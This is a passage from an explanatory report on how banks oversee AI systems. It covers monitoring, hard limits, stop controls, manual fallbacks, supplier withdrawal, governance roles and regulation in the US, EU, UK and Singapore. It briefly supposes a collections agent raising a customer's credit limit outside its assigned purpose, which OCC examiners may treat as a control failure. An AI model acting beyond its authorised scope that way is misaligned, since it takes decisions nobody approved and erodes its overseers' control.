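The IT department would see nothing wrong, because the system is online, answers within a second and reports no errors. According to the National Law Review, the OCC notes in the framework it published for its examiners in November 2026 that an AI system can run normally in technical terms while taking harmful actions.

Staff therefore need to monitor what the system does. Over a ten-hour day it normally stops about 15 payments an hour, and the count would rarely exceed 30 by chance. After the update it stops 50 an hour, so staff checking an hourly count would notice the problem on Monday morning, while customers' complaints might not reveal it until Wednesday.

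A signal is useful only if someone reads it. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software, which was not AI, caused the US stockbroker Knight Capital to lose more than $460 million. According to the US securities regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders without counting the shares it had already traded. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

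Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that identified an error in the old code. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the server with those entering it. The same comparison would work for an AI agent's payments.

### Warnings and hard limits

A person taking an action can dismiss a warning but cannot override a hard limit, which blocks the action. Citigroup's London trading business had both controls in May 2022, when a trader made one of the largest typing errors on record. The trading software followed fixed rules, so this was not an AI failure.

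A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for index units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, says a single pop-up then listed 711 warning messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Hard limits triggered 65 of the messages, and the trader dismissed the other 646 together.

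The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces what happened to the order:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Order as entered | $444 billion |
| Left after two hard limits in the order-entry system | $196 billion |
| Left after further automatic blocks, and sent to the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the order | $1.4 billion |

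The automatic controls blocked most of the order, but the warnings did not stop any of it. Between the first and second blocks, the trader clicked "OK" on another pop-up that gave the total as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the PRA fined it £33.9 million.

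Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the total value of an order, although the bank's New York desk had introduced one in May 2013. London's hard limit for shares in any one company was $2 billion, which Citigroup later cut to $250 million. London also had a warning for orders above $100 million in total, but the price feed was down that morning, so the software could not calculate the total. The software displayed a message about this at the bottom of the list of 711 warnings. A safer design blocks the order whenever the software lacks the data to check it.

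A bank should also check whether the limits on an AI system cover total amounts and what happens when data are missing. An agent allowed to make refunds of up to €500 each could make 2,000 of them in an hour, paying out €1 million without breaking its limit. The bank therefore also needs a limit on the hourly total.

Hard limits also need to be reviewed, and they are little better than warnings if their users can change them. In March 2020, Citigroup raised the price movement that would suspend trading in a share from 5% to 15% because Covid had made markets volatile, and it did not review the new level until after the error. The PRA also found that traders on other desks had changed one of their own limits 985 times in about a year without the required approval.

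Strict limits can also block legitimate actions, such as a company's payment for a new building, so someone else must be available to approve exceptions. Limits are harder to choose for fraud detection. If software released every payment after the system had stopped 30 in an hour, it would contain the fault in the example but also let criminals through during a real wave of fraud. When the system reaches that limit, the software should alert a person instead.

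### What a stop control must do

Senior staff at Knight saw an unusually large position building up as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring tool could not stop the orders, did not display the account's $2 million limit, and fell behind as trading increased. The company had no procedure for halting the software, so it stayed connected to the market while technicians looked for the fault. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

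Someone needs the authority to stop a system before anyone knows what is wrong with it. The stop control also has to work quickly. A Citigroup trader noticed a problem at 09:07 but needed several attempts to cancel the order, and succeeded only at 09:10:30.

Payments that an AI agent has already prepared may still go out after the bank closes the program, so stopping the agent takes further steps. The steps that the National Law Review (2026) draws from the OCC framework include suspending the agent, revoking its access and preserving its instructions and activity logs. Without the logs, the bank may not be able to work out later whom the agent affected.

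Shutting down an AI system completely can do more harm than the fault that prompted it. In the fraud example, the faulty system delays 350 genuine payments a day, but it still catches criminals. If the bank switches the system off, it must either release payments unchecked or hold them until staff can review them.

Stopping the AI for only some customers may be enough. If the customers from the takeover make 700 of the 10,000 payments, the bank can switch off the AI for them and have staff check their payments by hand. This works only if the bank has built the system so that it can be switched off for one group at a time, and is confident that the fault does not affect other customers.

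### Choosing cases when staff can handle a tenth

Suppose the bank cannot tell how far the fault extends and stops the whole system. It has 25 trained staff who can each check 40 payments a day, or 1,000 in total, which is 10% of the normal volume. The table divides a day's payments into groups by the information the bank has without the AI:

| Group | Payments | Share that are fraudulent | Average amount | Expected loss per unchecked payment | Expected loss for the group |
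|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large payments to new recipients | 400 | 1% | €20,000 | €200 | €80,000 |
| Payments soon after a change of password or phone | 600 | 4% | €2,000 | €80 | €48,000 |
| Other payments to new recipients | 3,000 | 0.5% | €1,000 | €5 | €15,000 |
| Wages and rent | 1,000 | 0.1% | €3,000 | €3 | €3,000 |
| Payments to familiar recipients | 5,000 | 0.02% | €500 | €0.10 | €500 |
| Total | 10,000 | | | | €146,500 |

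If staff check payments in the order they arrive, they will check about a tenth of each group and prevent roughly €14,650 of fraud, assuming they recognise every case. If they check the first two groups instead, they will prevent €128,000, or €102,400 if they recognise only 80% of the fraud.

The bank still has to decide what to do with the other 9,000 payments. Releasing wages, rent and payments to familiar recipients costs an expected €3,500 a day, which is reasonable for paying people on time. The choice is less clear for the 3,000 other payments to new recipients. Releasing them costs €15,000 a day, but holding them delays 2,985 honest payments to stop 15 fraudulent ones. After three days of holding them, the bank would have a backlog of 9,000 payments, enough to occupy the whole team for nine days.

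As a compromise, the bank can ask these customers to confirm the payment through a separate channel and release it if they do. Staff should also check a small random sample of released payments, as in below-threshold testing. Moving 50 daily checks from the second group to this sample would let through about €4,000 more in expected fraud, but it could reveal a new scheme early.

A bank can sensibly consider more than expected loss when ordering the queue. It might move elderly customers up because a loss of €2,000 could be most of their savings. It could also borrow staff from lending, where many applications can wait a few days. Managers need to settle these priorities before an emergency, or staff will probably start with the customers who complain most.

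The figure of 1,000 payments a day also assumes that staff are practised at checking payments by hand. If they rarely do it and need 16 minutes per payment instead of ten, the team can check only 625 a day and prevent €98,000 of fraud instead of €128,000. To keep them practised, the bank could have each of them spend one day a month on real cases without seeing the AI's answer, which would take 25 working days a month across the team.

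Citigroup's error shows how fallbacks can fail together. The trader entered the order by hand because a tool for working out its contents was unavailable. Because the price feed was also down, the box the trader used to check the order's value showed minus 58 million, close enough to the expected number to look right. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the colleague covering for them did not pass on 284 alerts about oversized orders. A second monitoring team, whose software had filtered out most of the alerts it received, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

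### When a supplier's model becomes unavailable

A bank can also lose an AI system that works well. During an outage, the supplier usually intends to restore the same model, so less urgent work can wait. After a forced update, the bank has to rerun its test cases, as described earlier. Withdrawal by the supplier is harder to plan for because the model may never return.

The suspension that Lagarde described, in which European users lost access to two models, shows how little notice a bank may get. The US AI company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to *Grounded*, an AI Central newsletter article, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably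 separate these users from the rest, so it disabled both models for everyone.

By 9:59 p.m., requests from customers' software were returning errors. The whole process had taken less than five hours, and at a bank in Frankfurt it was nearly 4 a.m. on a Saturday.

According to the Estonian news report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee, 2026), new sessions in Anthropic's own products switched to the user's default model or to an older one, Claude Opus 4.8, so some users may not have noticed the change at once. Staff who see an error message know that they need the fallback, but after an automatic switch an analyst could keep drafting credit memos with a model the bank had never tested for that purpose. The bank should record which model wrote each memo and allow automatic switching only between models it has tested.

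Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few banks can have depended on it. Customers could also switch easily to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available. A bank that had used a model for a year and then lost every model from that supplier would need a second supplier. Keeping one ready means maintaining two sets of instructions and running every test twice. A single government order could still cover both suppliers if they are in the same country, so the bank also needs some staff who can do the most important work without AI.

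### Finding and correcting past decisions

Suppose nobody in the fraud example watches the hourly count, and the bank discovers the fault halfway through Wednesday's working day. By then, the system has handled about 25,000 payments since Monday's update and wrongly stopped about 875. The bank should examine every decision since the update, not just those since the first complaint.

The quickest way to find them is to run all 25,000 through the previous version and compare the results. This may also reveal payments that the new version released but the previous one would have stopped, including frauds that the victims have not yet noticed. The previous version makes mistakes too, so staff need to check the cases where the results differ. If the supplier no longer offers the previous version, the bank can review every payment by customers from the takeover, plus a random sample of the rest.

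Releasing the 875 payments does not fully correct the error. A tenant whose rent arrived late may owe a fee, which the bank should reimburse. The bank may also have marked customers as suspected fraudsters, and other systems may have copied the mark. If the wrong decisions stay in the training data, the next version of the model could learn to repeat them.

Loan decisions are harder to correct. An applicant whom a faulty model rejected in March may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate by June, so a new offer would come too late. The bank would have to decide whether to pay compensation. It could not contact the applicant if it had deleted the application, as the Chinese lender described earlier had to do under privacy law. Banks should therefore keep these records for as long as a correction might be needed, within the limits of the law.

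Some actions cannot be undone. Citigroup's trader could cancel the rest of the order, but not the $1.4 billion of sales that other investors had already accepted.

### Conditions for restarting

Managers will want the system back quickly, especially if customers are waiting. The bank should therefore write down the conditions for restarting before it needs them. For the fraud system, they might be that:

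- staff can reproduce the fault and explain it;
- the repaired version decides the 875 payments correctly and passes the bank's usual tests;
- someone outside the team that runs the system has approved the restart;
- the bank has set a level, such as 30 stopped payments an hour, at which it will switch the system off again.

The repaired system can first score payments without deciding them, then decide 5% of them, and then take over the rest. This gradual restart helps only if someone examines the results at each stage. Knight had also introduced its new code in stages over several days, but nobody checked whether all eight servers had received it.

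A narrow repair can also leave the underlying weakness in place. The SEC (2013) criticised Knight for reacting to earlier incidents too narrowly, without properly considering their root causes. In the fraud example, correcting the customer records from one takeover would not prevent the same error after the next one. The bank would also need to find out why the software treated a missing date as a sign of a new customer.

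### AI investment and operational losses

The Citigroup and Knight cases show how automated systems can fail, but not how often they do. McLemore and Mihov (2025), in *AI and Operational Losses*, looked for a wider pattern in confidential data that large US banks report to the Federal Reserve. Operational losses come from failures of processes, people or systems, or from outside events, and include losses from fraud, fines and outages. The data cover 259,408 losses of at least $20,000 at 36 banking groups from 2010 to 2018.

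The study measured AI investment by the share of a bank's employees whose CVs showed AI skills. When that share was one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between banks, quarterly losses as a share of assets were 24% higher. For the median bank, this came to about $12 million a quarter. Very large losses were also more frequent.

Banks that suffer many losses might hire AI specialists to prevent more, which would also link AI investment to higher losses. To test this explanation, McLemore and Mihov compared banks that had recruited from different universities before commercial demand for AI took off. Banks with ties to universities strong in AI research found it easier to hire specialists later, and the AI investment predicted by these ties was still associated with higher losses. McLemore and Mihov also found that losses rose about a year after a bank increased its AI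 staff, while future increases in AI staff did not predict current losses.

This makes a causal effect plausible but does not prove it. With only 36 banks, a test can easily miss a real link in the opposite direction. Banks with ties to those universities may also differ in other ways, although the result held when the researchers accounted for general computer-science recruitment, local labour markets and earlier losses. Frame, McLemore and Mihov (2024), in *Financial Innovation and Risk*, found higher operational losses at banks with more financial patents, so innovation in general may explain part of the result. The later study still finds a link between AI and losses after accounting for patents.

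Even if AI investment did raise losses, the study does not show that AI models made the mistakes. The link was clearest for fraud by outsiders, but it also appeared for system failures and for problems with customers and products. It was not statistically significant for processing and transaction errors, which would normally include mistakes like Citigroup's. The study also counts specialists rather than the systems they built, and its data end before banks began to use generative AI.

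The increase lasted no more than about a year, which fits the idea that banks have the most trouble while they are introducing new systems. It was also smaller at banks with stronger risk management, though this finding rests on ratings for only 17 banks, with the 2013 ratings reused for later years. A bank therefore has good reason to practise stopping a new AI system before launch and again during its first year.

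### An exercise for the whole sequence

The National Law Review's advice to banks on the OCC framework suggests adding AI failures to tabletop exercises, in which managers talk through an imagined emergency. These exercises are inexpensive and can reveal that two people each think the other has the authority to stop a system, but they don't test whether the stop control works or measure how many payments staff can check in an hour.

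For a fuller test, the bank can use a copy of its fraud system and 6,000 past payments. The organisers alter 240 of the records so that long-standing customers look new. The staff on duty know that an exercise will take place that month, but not the date or the fault.

| Stage | What the organisers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Run the altered payments while all technical indicators look normal | Time until someone raises the alarm |
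| Limit and stop | Make the person with authority unavailable | Time until a deputy acts, and payments that leave after the stop |
| Work without AI | Switch off the real system for an hour for a small share of payments | Payments checked per person, errors, and whether urgent cases come first |
| Find those affected | Ask for a list of the altered records | How many of the 240 are on it, and how many unaffected customers |
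| Correct | Choose 20 cases for full correction | Whether every copy of the record changes |
| Restart | Supply a repaired version with a second fault | Whether staff find the fault before approving it |

The hour without AI is the only part of the test that affects customers. It may delay some genuine payments or let a fraudulent one through, so the bank should start with small payments and be ready to compensate anyone who loses money. Without this hour, the bank would have to guess how much work its staff can handle manually.

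The exercise should follow payments across every system they normally pass through. Citigroup had tested its trading systems one at a time, and the PRA concluded that following orders across them could have exposed the gaps. To test the loss of a supplier, the organisers can tell staff on a Friday evening that a model will become unavailable in five hours, then check whether the bank can still produce its most urgent credit memos on Monday.

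When the bank repeats the exercise, the organisers should plant a different fault, because staff who remember the last one will look there first.

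## What boards, executives and supervisors are responsible for

The results of such an exercise matter only if someone with authority reads them and funds the fixes. At TD Bank, managers repeatedly rejected staff proposals to close the gap in its monitoring, and better software would not have changed that. A bank has to settle in advance who makes decisions, what information they see and when staff must report a problem to them. Supervisors and courts determine what happens if those decision-makers fail.

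### Who decides what

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to pay out business loans of up to €50,000 without a person approving each payment. Responsibility could be divided like this:

| Role | What they do | What they should avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Sets the loss and customer harm it will accept, and lists the actions that always need a person | Judging the technical tests itself |
| Chief risk officer | Approves or refuses the launch, and can order the agent off | Owning the agent or sharing its sales target |
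| Owner of the system, here the head of business lending | Answers for the agent's results, sets its permissions and pays for repairs | Passing the responsibility to IT or the supplier |
| Independent validators | Test the agent before launch and after each change, and list what they could not test | Reporting to the owner |
| Internal audit | Checks the others' work by tracing samples back to the original records | Designing controls that it will later inspect |

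The agent's owner should come from the business unit that benefits from it. The IT department can keep the agent online, but it cannot judge whether a borrower has met the conditions for a payout. The bank also needs to record one person as the owner, because if it lists "lending and IT", each department can reasonably wait for the other to act.

Board members rarely know enough to test an AI system, but they can ask how much money it could send to the wrong accounts before anyone stopped it. If the system can make 40 payouts an hour of up to €50,000 each, and staff check its work once an hour, it could misdirect €2 million between checks. A board that will accept a loss of no more than €500,000 can either limit payouts to that amount between hourly checks, which delays some customers' payouts on busy days, or have staff check every 15 minutes, which costs more.

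The chief risk officer's power to refuse a launch is hard to use when the chief executive has already promised investors the savings. The board can protect this power by requiring the chief executive to report every refusal they overrule. A small bank with nobody to spare as a validator can hire an outside firm or borrow an analyst from another department, as long as the person who tests the agent gains nothing from its launch.

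The OCC's November 2026 framework for examiners divides the work similarly. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the board and senior management may name accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI, and receive information about the important uses. The OCC also suggests a complete inventory of AI systems, with approvals at key stages of each system's life. Some large banks are building such arrangements. JPMorgan Chase told the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks and regulators, that its practices for AI agents include clear human accountability, human override and defined points at which riskier actions go to a person.

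### A one-page report for executives

Executives cannot read every monitoring report, so someone has to choose what they see. The easiest choice is an average, which can improve while part of the system gets worse. In this invented example, a bank learns of 1,000 frauds in each of two quarters, and its target is to catch 85% of them:

| Type of fraud | Frauds per quarter | Caught, first quarter | Caught, second quarter | Value missed, second quarter |
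|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 800 | 760 (95%) | 776 (97%) | €4,800 |
| Transfers by customers under 70 | 140 | 119 (85%) | 119 (85%) | €63,000 |
| Transfers by customers aged 70 or over | 60 | 21 (35%) | 12 (20%) | €432,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 907 (90.7%) | €499,800 |

The system now misses four out of five frauds against older customers, who account for 86% of the money lost. A report that showed only the overall detection rate would still give the system a green rating, because that rate rises and stays above the target. Card fraud dominates the average because it is common, although each case costs only about €200.

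A more useful page would give the worst segment next to the average and would also list what the bank does not know. It might look like this:

| Item | This quarter | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses by consequence | 40 AI systems: 3 critical, 7 high, 12 moderate, 18 low. One moved from moderate to high because it can now email customers | Chief risk officer |
| Known blind spots | Fraud system catches 20% of transfer fraud against customers aged 70 or over, down from 35% | Head of payments |
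| Untested segments | 1,900 loans to sole traders with less than a year of accounts | Head of lending |
| Override results | 400 rejections overturned a year ago; 36 borrowers (9%) have defaulted, against a break-even rate of 7.7% | Head of lending |
| Incidents | Two. One affected 310 customers, of whom 20 are still waiting for a correction | Head of operations |
| Overdue fixes | Five. The oldest, an hourly limit on refunds, is 140 days late | Head of payments |

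Each line should prompt a different discussion. The override result looks bad, but chance could easily produce 36 defaults when the break-even number is about 31, so it is more sensible to read the officers' reasons than to take away their discretion. There is no such doubt about the refund limit, because somebody agreed to install it and has not done so.

Untested segments are the item managers are most likely to leave out of a report, since nothing has gone wrong there yet. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC thinks internal reports may include incidents, owners, significant changes, exceptions to controls and corrections for customers. The summary does not mention untested segments or override results. The OCC does suggest monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, which a bank can hardly do without separating its results by group.

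A page this short depends on the honesty of the people who fill it in. Internal audit can check it by choosing one line each quarter and tracing it back to the original records. An auditor who did this with TD Bank's claim to monitor Zelle would have found that the bank's monitoring rules could flag very little.

### Escalation triggers

Some problems cannot wait for a quarterly report. For these, the bank sets escalation triggers, each with a person, a deadline and a step that follows if that person does not respond. The names and levels below are invented:

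| Trigger | Who must act | Deadline | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud system stops more than 30 payments in an hour | M. Keller, head of payments | 15 minutes | The duty manager switches off the system for the affected customers |
| An agent makes a payment without the required approval | S. Okafor, head of operations | 30 minutes | IT revokes the agent's access to payments |
| Defaults in any segment of at least 300 loans reach twice the predicted rate | L. Brandt, head of lending | 5 working days | All new applications in the segment go to a loan officer |
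| Reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors in a month | P. Moreau, head of credit review | 10 working days | The bank halves each reviewer's daily cases |
| A repair to a critical system is 30 days late | J. Lind, chief risk officer | Next risk committee meeting | The committee's chair suspends the system |

The deadlines differ because harm builds up at different speeds. An agent can make hundreds of wrong payments in an afternoon, while a badly priced group of loans loses money over months. The last column covers times when people are on holiday or miss calls. It also gives junior staff permission to act without having to guess whether a senior manager would approve.

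The minimum of 300 loans in the third row keeps the trigger from going off so often that it loses its effect. If a segment has 300 loans and a true default rate of 3%, defaults will reach 18, twice the expected nine, about once in 200 years. A bank with 100 such segments would have a false alarm roughly every two years. If the segments had only 50 loans each, three defaults would set off the trigger. That would happen by chance in about 19% of years, so the head of lending would receive about 19 false alarms a year. Because the trigger doesn't cover segments below the minimum, they need some other check, such as a loan officer's review.

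### US guidance for examiners

From 2011, US banks managed their models under joint guidance from the OCC and the Federal Reserve. These two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that guidance in April 2026. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), describes principles for developing, testing and governing models. The agencies expect these principles to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI and AI agents from the new guidance because both are new and changing quickly. They also said they would not criticise a bank for failing to comply with the guidance.

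That left banks without model guidance for the systems they were adopting fastest. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, complains that bankers must work out many of the problems with AI agents themselves. It cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but few people used the technology in 2021, so almost any later number would look like a steep rise.

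The agencies said in April that they would soon publish a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. In June, a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, still described the request as planned. But three people familiar with the examinations told Reuters that examiners had already begun asking whether banks could shut a system down, who had the authority to intervene, and how the bank would leave a supplier after a security breach.

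On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative AI and agents. The bulletin's title is the federal government's new term for AI, from an executive order that autumn. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

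The OCC (2026) tells examiners that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the seven factors behind the OCC's risk tiers: the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well staff can explain the output, and the system's origin.

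Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces the four tiers, which the OCC offers as illustrations:

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly and at least partly by itself; hard to reverse; large effect on customers or finances | Payment agent that acts alone; real-time credit decisions; release of payments held for suspected fraud |
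| 2: High | Acts directly while a person watches, or strongly influences a decision | AI-assisted loan assessment; messages that an agent sends to customers; handling of money-laundering alerts |
| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; research |
| 4: Low | No direct action and no customer or financial data | Office tools; answers to employees' general questions |

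The tool that drafted the furniture maker's credit memo shows that choosing a tier can be hard. Summarizing documents for a memo belongs in Tier 3, but the tool also recommended renewing a €5 million loan, which looks more like the assisted loan assessment in Tier 2. If loan officers nearly always follow its recommendation, Tier 2 fits better, whatever the bank calls the tool. The bank needs its override records to see how often they do and classify the tool properly.

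Those records also help with the OCC's test of human oversight. According to the National Law Review, a reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, change or stop what the system does. Crowell & Moring quote the OCC's warning against reducing the human role to "a nominal click". The five reviewers described earlier would fail on capacity, because splitting 2,000 cases a day among them leaves each with about a minute per case in 6.5 working hours. An officer who sees the furniture maker's memo but not the loan file would fail on information.

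A reviewer can meet all four conditions and still make decisions worse, as the experiments on lending showed. The test covers only what a person needs in order to intervene. To find out whether the interventions help, a bank has to measure the results of overrides and planted errors.

Crowell & Moring report that OCC examiners may also treat activity outside a system's purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. For example, if an agent assigned to collections also raises a customer's credit limit, the bank has a problem even if the customer deserves the higher limit, because nobody authorised the agent to make that decision and the next customer may not deserve the increase.

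### What US examiners can enforce

The framework creates no new duties, so an examiner who finds a weakness must rely on other powers. The usual formal step is a "matter requiring attention", a written finding the bank must address. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reported in August that the two agencies had directed examiners to focus on material financial risks. According to Crowell & Moring, a formal finding has since 2 November required either an actual breach of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets the criteria for material financial risk. Examiners can still raise other concerns informally.

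This standard fits some AI failures better than others. An agent that could send €2 million an hour to the wrong accounts might threaten a small bank's finances, and an examiner could act before any loss occurred. But the bank described earlier gave up only €102,000 in profit when it refused credit to 470 people who would have repaid. That is unlikely to count as a material financial risk, so the examiner would probably need evidence that the bank had broken a law.

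Existing laws cover much of what banks use AI for. US lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision and must not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex. Other laws govern electronic payments, misleading statements to customers and money laundering. In the framework, the OCC confirms that AI does not change these obligations. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) notes that one of the OCC's concerns is whether staff can trace an AI system's output to a reason good enough for a rejection notice. After an error, the OCC suggests that banks identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent verify that the correction is complete.

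The OCC supervises national banks, so other authorities also matter. According to Steptoe, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published its own AI framework for state examiners in September 2026. State attorneys general can also bring cases under their states' consumer laws.

### The Massachusetts case against Earnest

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. She alleged that Earnest had not properly tested its automated lending models for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. One model used the average default rate of the college an applicant had attended. This is a clear stand-in variable for race, because it judges a borrower partly by how others from the same college repaid, and the racial mix of students differs greatly between colleges.

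The attorney general also objected to a rule that automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card, which gives the right to live permanently in the United States. The rule was part of the same automated process, although a fixed rule is not AI. She alleged that some rejection notices gave inaccurate reasons. The company settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

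The settlement required Earnest to adopt written policies for its models, test the models for unfair results, assign people to oversee them and report to the attorney general. These are ordinary management duties, much like those in the table of roles above. Massachusetts relied on existing consumer protection and fair-lending law to demand them and did not need an AI law.

Federal supervision moved the other way in the same month, when the OCC removed disparate impact from its fair-lending examinations. Disparate impact means that a rule or model harms one group more than others without a sufficient business reason, even if the lender did not intend the harm. A proxy such as a college's default rate often causes this kind of harm. A national bank could therefore pass its federal examination with a model that a state attorney general would challenge.

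### Credit scoring in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or give them a credit score are classed as high-risk and subject to binding duties. Systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt from this class. The class also covers only the scoring of natural persons, not companies, so it would include the €10,000 personal loan but not the furniture maker's loan.

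Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system (usually the bank), to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a serious enough risk. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

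Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. It does not mention the opposite error, rejecting good advice, which was the main problem among the professionals in the European Commission's own experiment. A bank that follows the article closely could therefore train its loan officers to be more sceptical of a model they already trust too little.

The EU has postponed the start of the duties for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, individuals have to rely mainly on older law, especially the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply, for example when the person gives explicit consent, but even then the person can usually demand human intervention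 and contest the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. A bank had refused a loan to a woman in Germany after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

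Without this ruling, both companies could have avoided responsibility, the bureau by saying that it had decided nothing and the bank by saying that it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score. The ruling also makes loan officers' behaviour important evidence. Suppose a bank's officers handle 1,000 applications with low scores and approve five. The bank would find it difficult to show that people made the decisions behind the 995 rejections, even if an officer clicked on every one. If the officers approved 150 after interviews, the bank's case would be much stronger.

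In February 2025, the same court ruled on what a person can learn about such a decision. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data, and that sending her a complex formula would not be enough. An explanation could, for instance, describe how different data would have changed the result.

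### Named managers in the UK and Singapore's guidelines

The UK has no comparable AI law. The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, sets out five principles for managing model risk. They cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage from a weak model. It is aimed at banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

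SS1/23 is broader than the new US guidance in two ways. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so it can cover a system that writes text. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for important fixed rules that are not models. That would have been relevant to a monitoring system like TD Bank's, which the US guidance does not treat as a model.

UK law also makes individuals accountable. Under the senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. When a bank breaks a rule, regulators can act against the manager responsible for that area if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. SS1/23 asks banks to give one senior manager overall responsibility for model risk.

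The TSB case shows how an executive can be held personally responsible for overseeing a supplier, though it involved ordinary software. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that the bank supervised its main supplier adequately. Regulators would likewise ask a manager who bought an AI system from outside what they had done to check it.

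The risk of personal fines gives managers a reason to ask questions before a launch. It may also encourage them to collect signatures and reports that protect them without making the system safer, or to refuse useful systems because they would be blamed for a failure. The regime works best if managers can show which tests changed the design or delayed the launch, not just that a committee met.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. Boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk, and each institution would keep an inventory of its AI systems and rank them by their impact, their complexity and how much it relies on them. The proposed controls include human oversight, fairness, testing, monitoring and checks on suppliers. The guidelines would cover generative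 AI and agents, and institutions would have a year to adapt after the final version appears. The proposal puts in one document what the US agencies have divided between two, but guidelines are less strict than the EU's law.

### Flexible principles or binding rules

Supporters of flexible principles point to the pace of change. The people who spoke to Reuters said AI was advancing much faster than regulators could learn about it and write rules, so formal guidance might soon be out of date. The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said in May 2026 that banks were relying on their existing risk frameworks, but that the agencies should assess whether their guidance was fit for the future. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The EU had to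 postpone its own deadline by 16 months, which gives some support to the case for flexible principles.

Better Markets, a US non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, takes the opposite view. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation whenever AI contributes to an adverse credit decision, and independent audits of lending models. The group says the OCC's framework leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending.

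Phillip Basil, the group's director of economic growth and financial stability, said that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for risk. Morrison Foerster's summary shows that the OCC does discuss their role, including naming accountable executives, but it describes what they "may" do, which is weaker than making them responsible. Basil's criticism that the framework is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk category is stronger, because the OCC says that banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk and then suggests that boards may set one.

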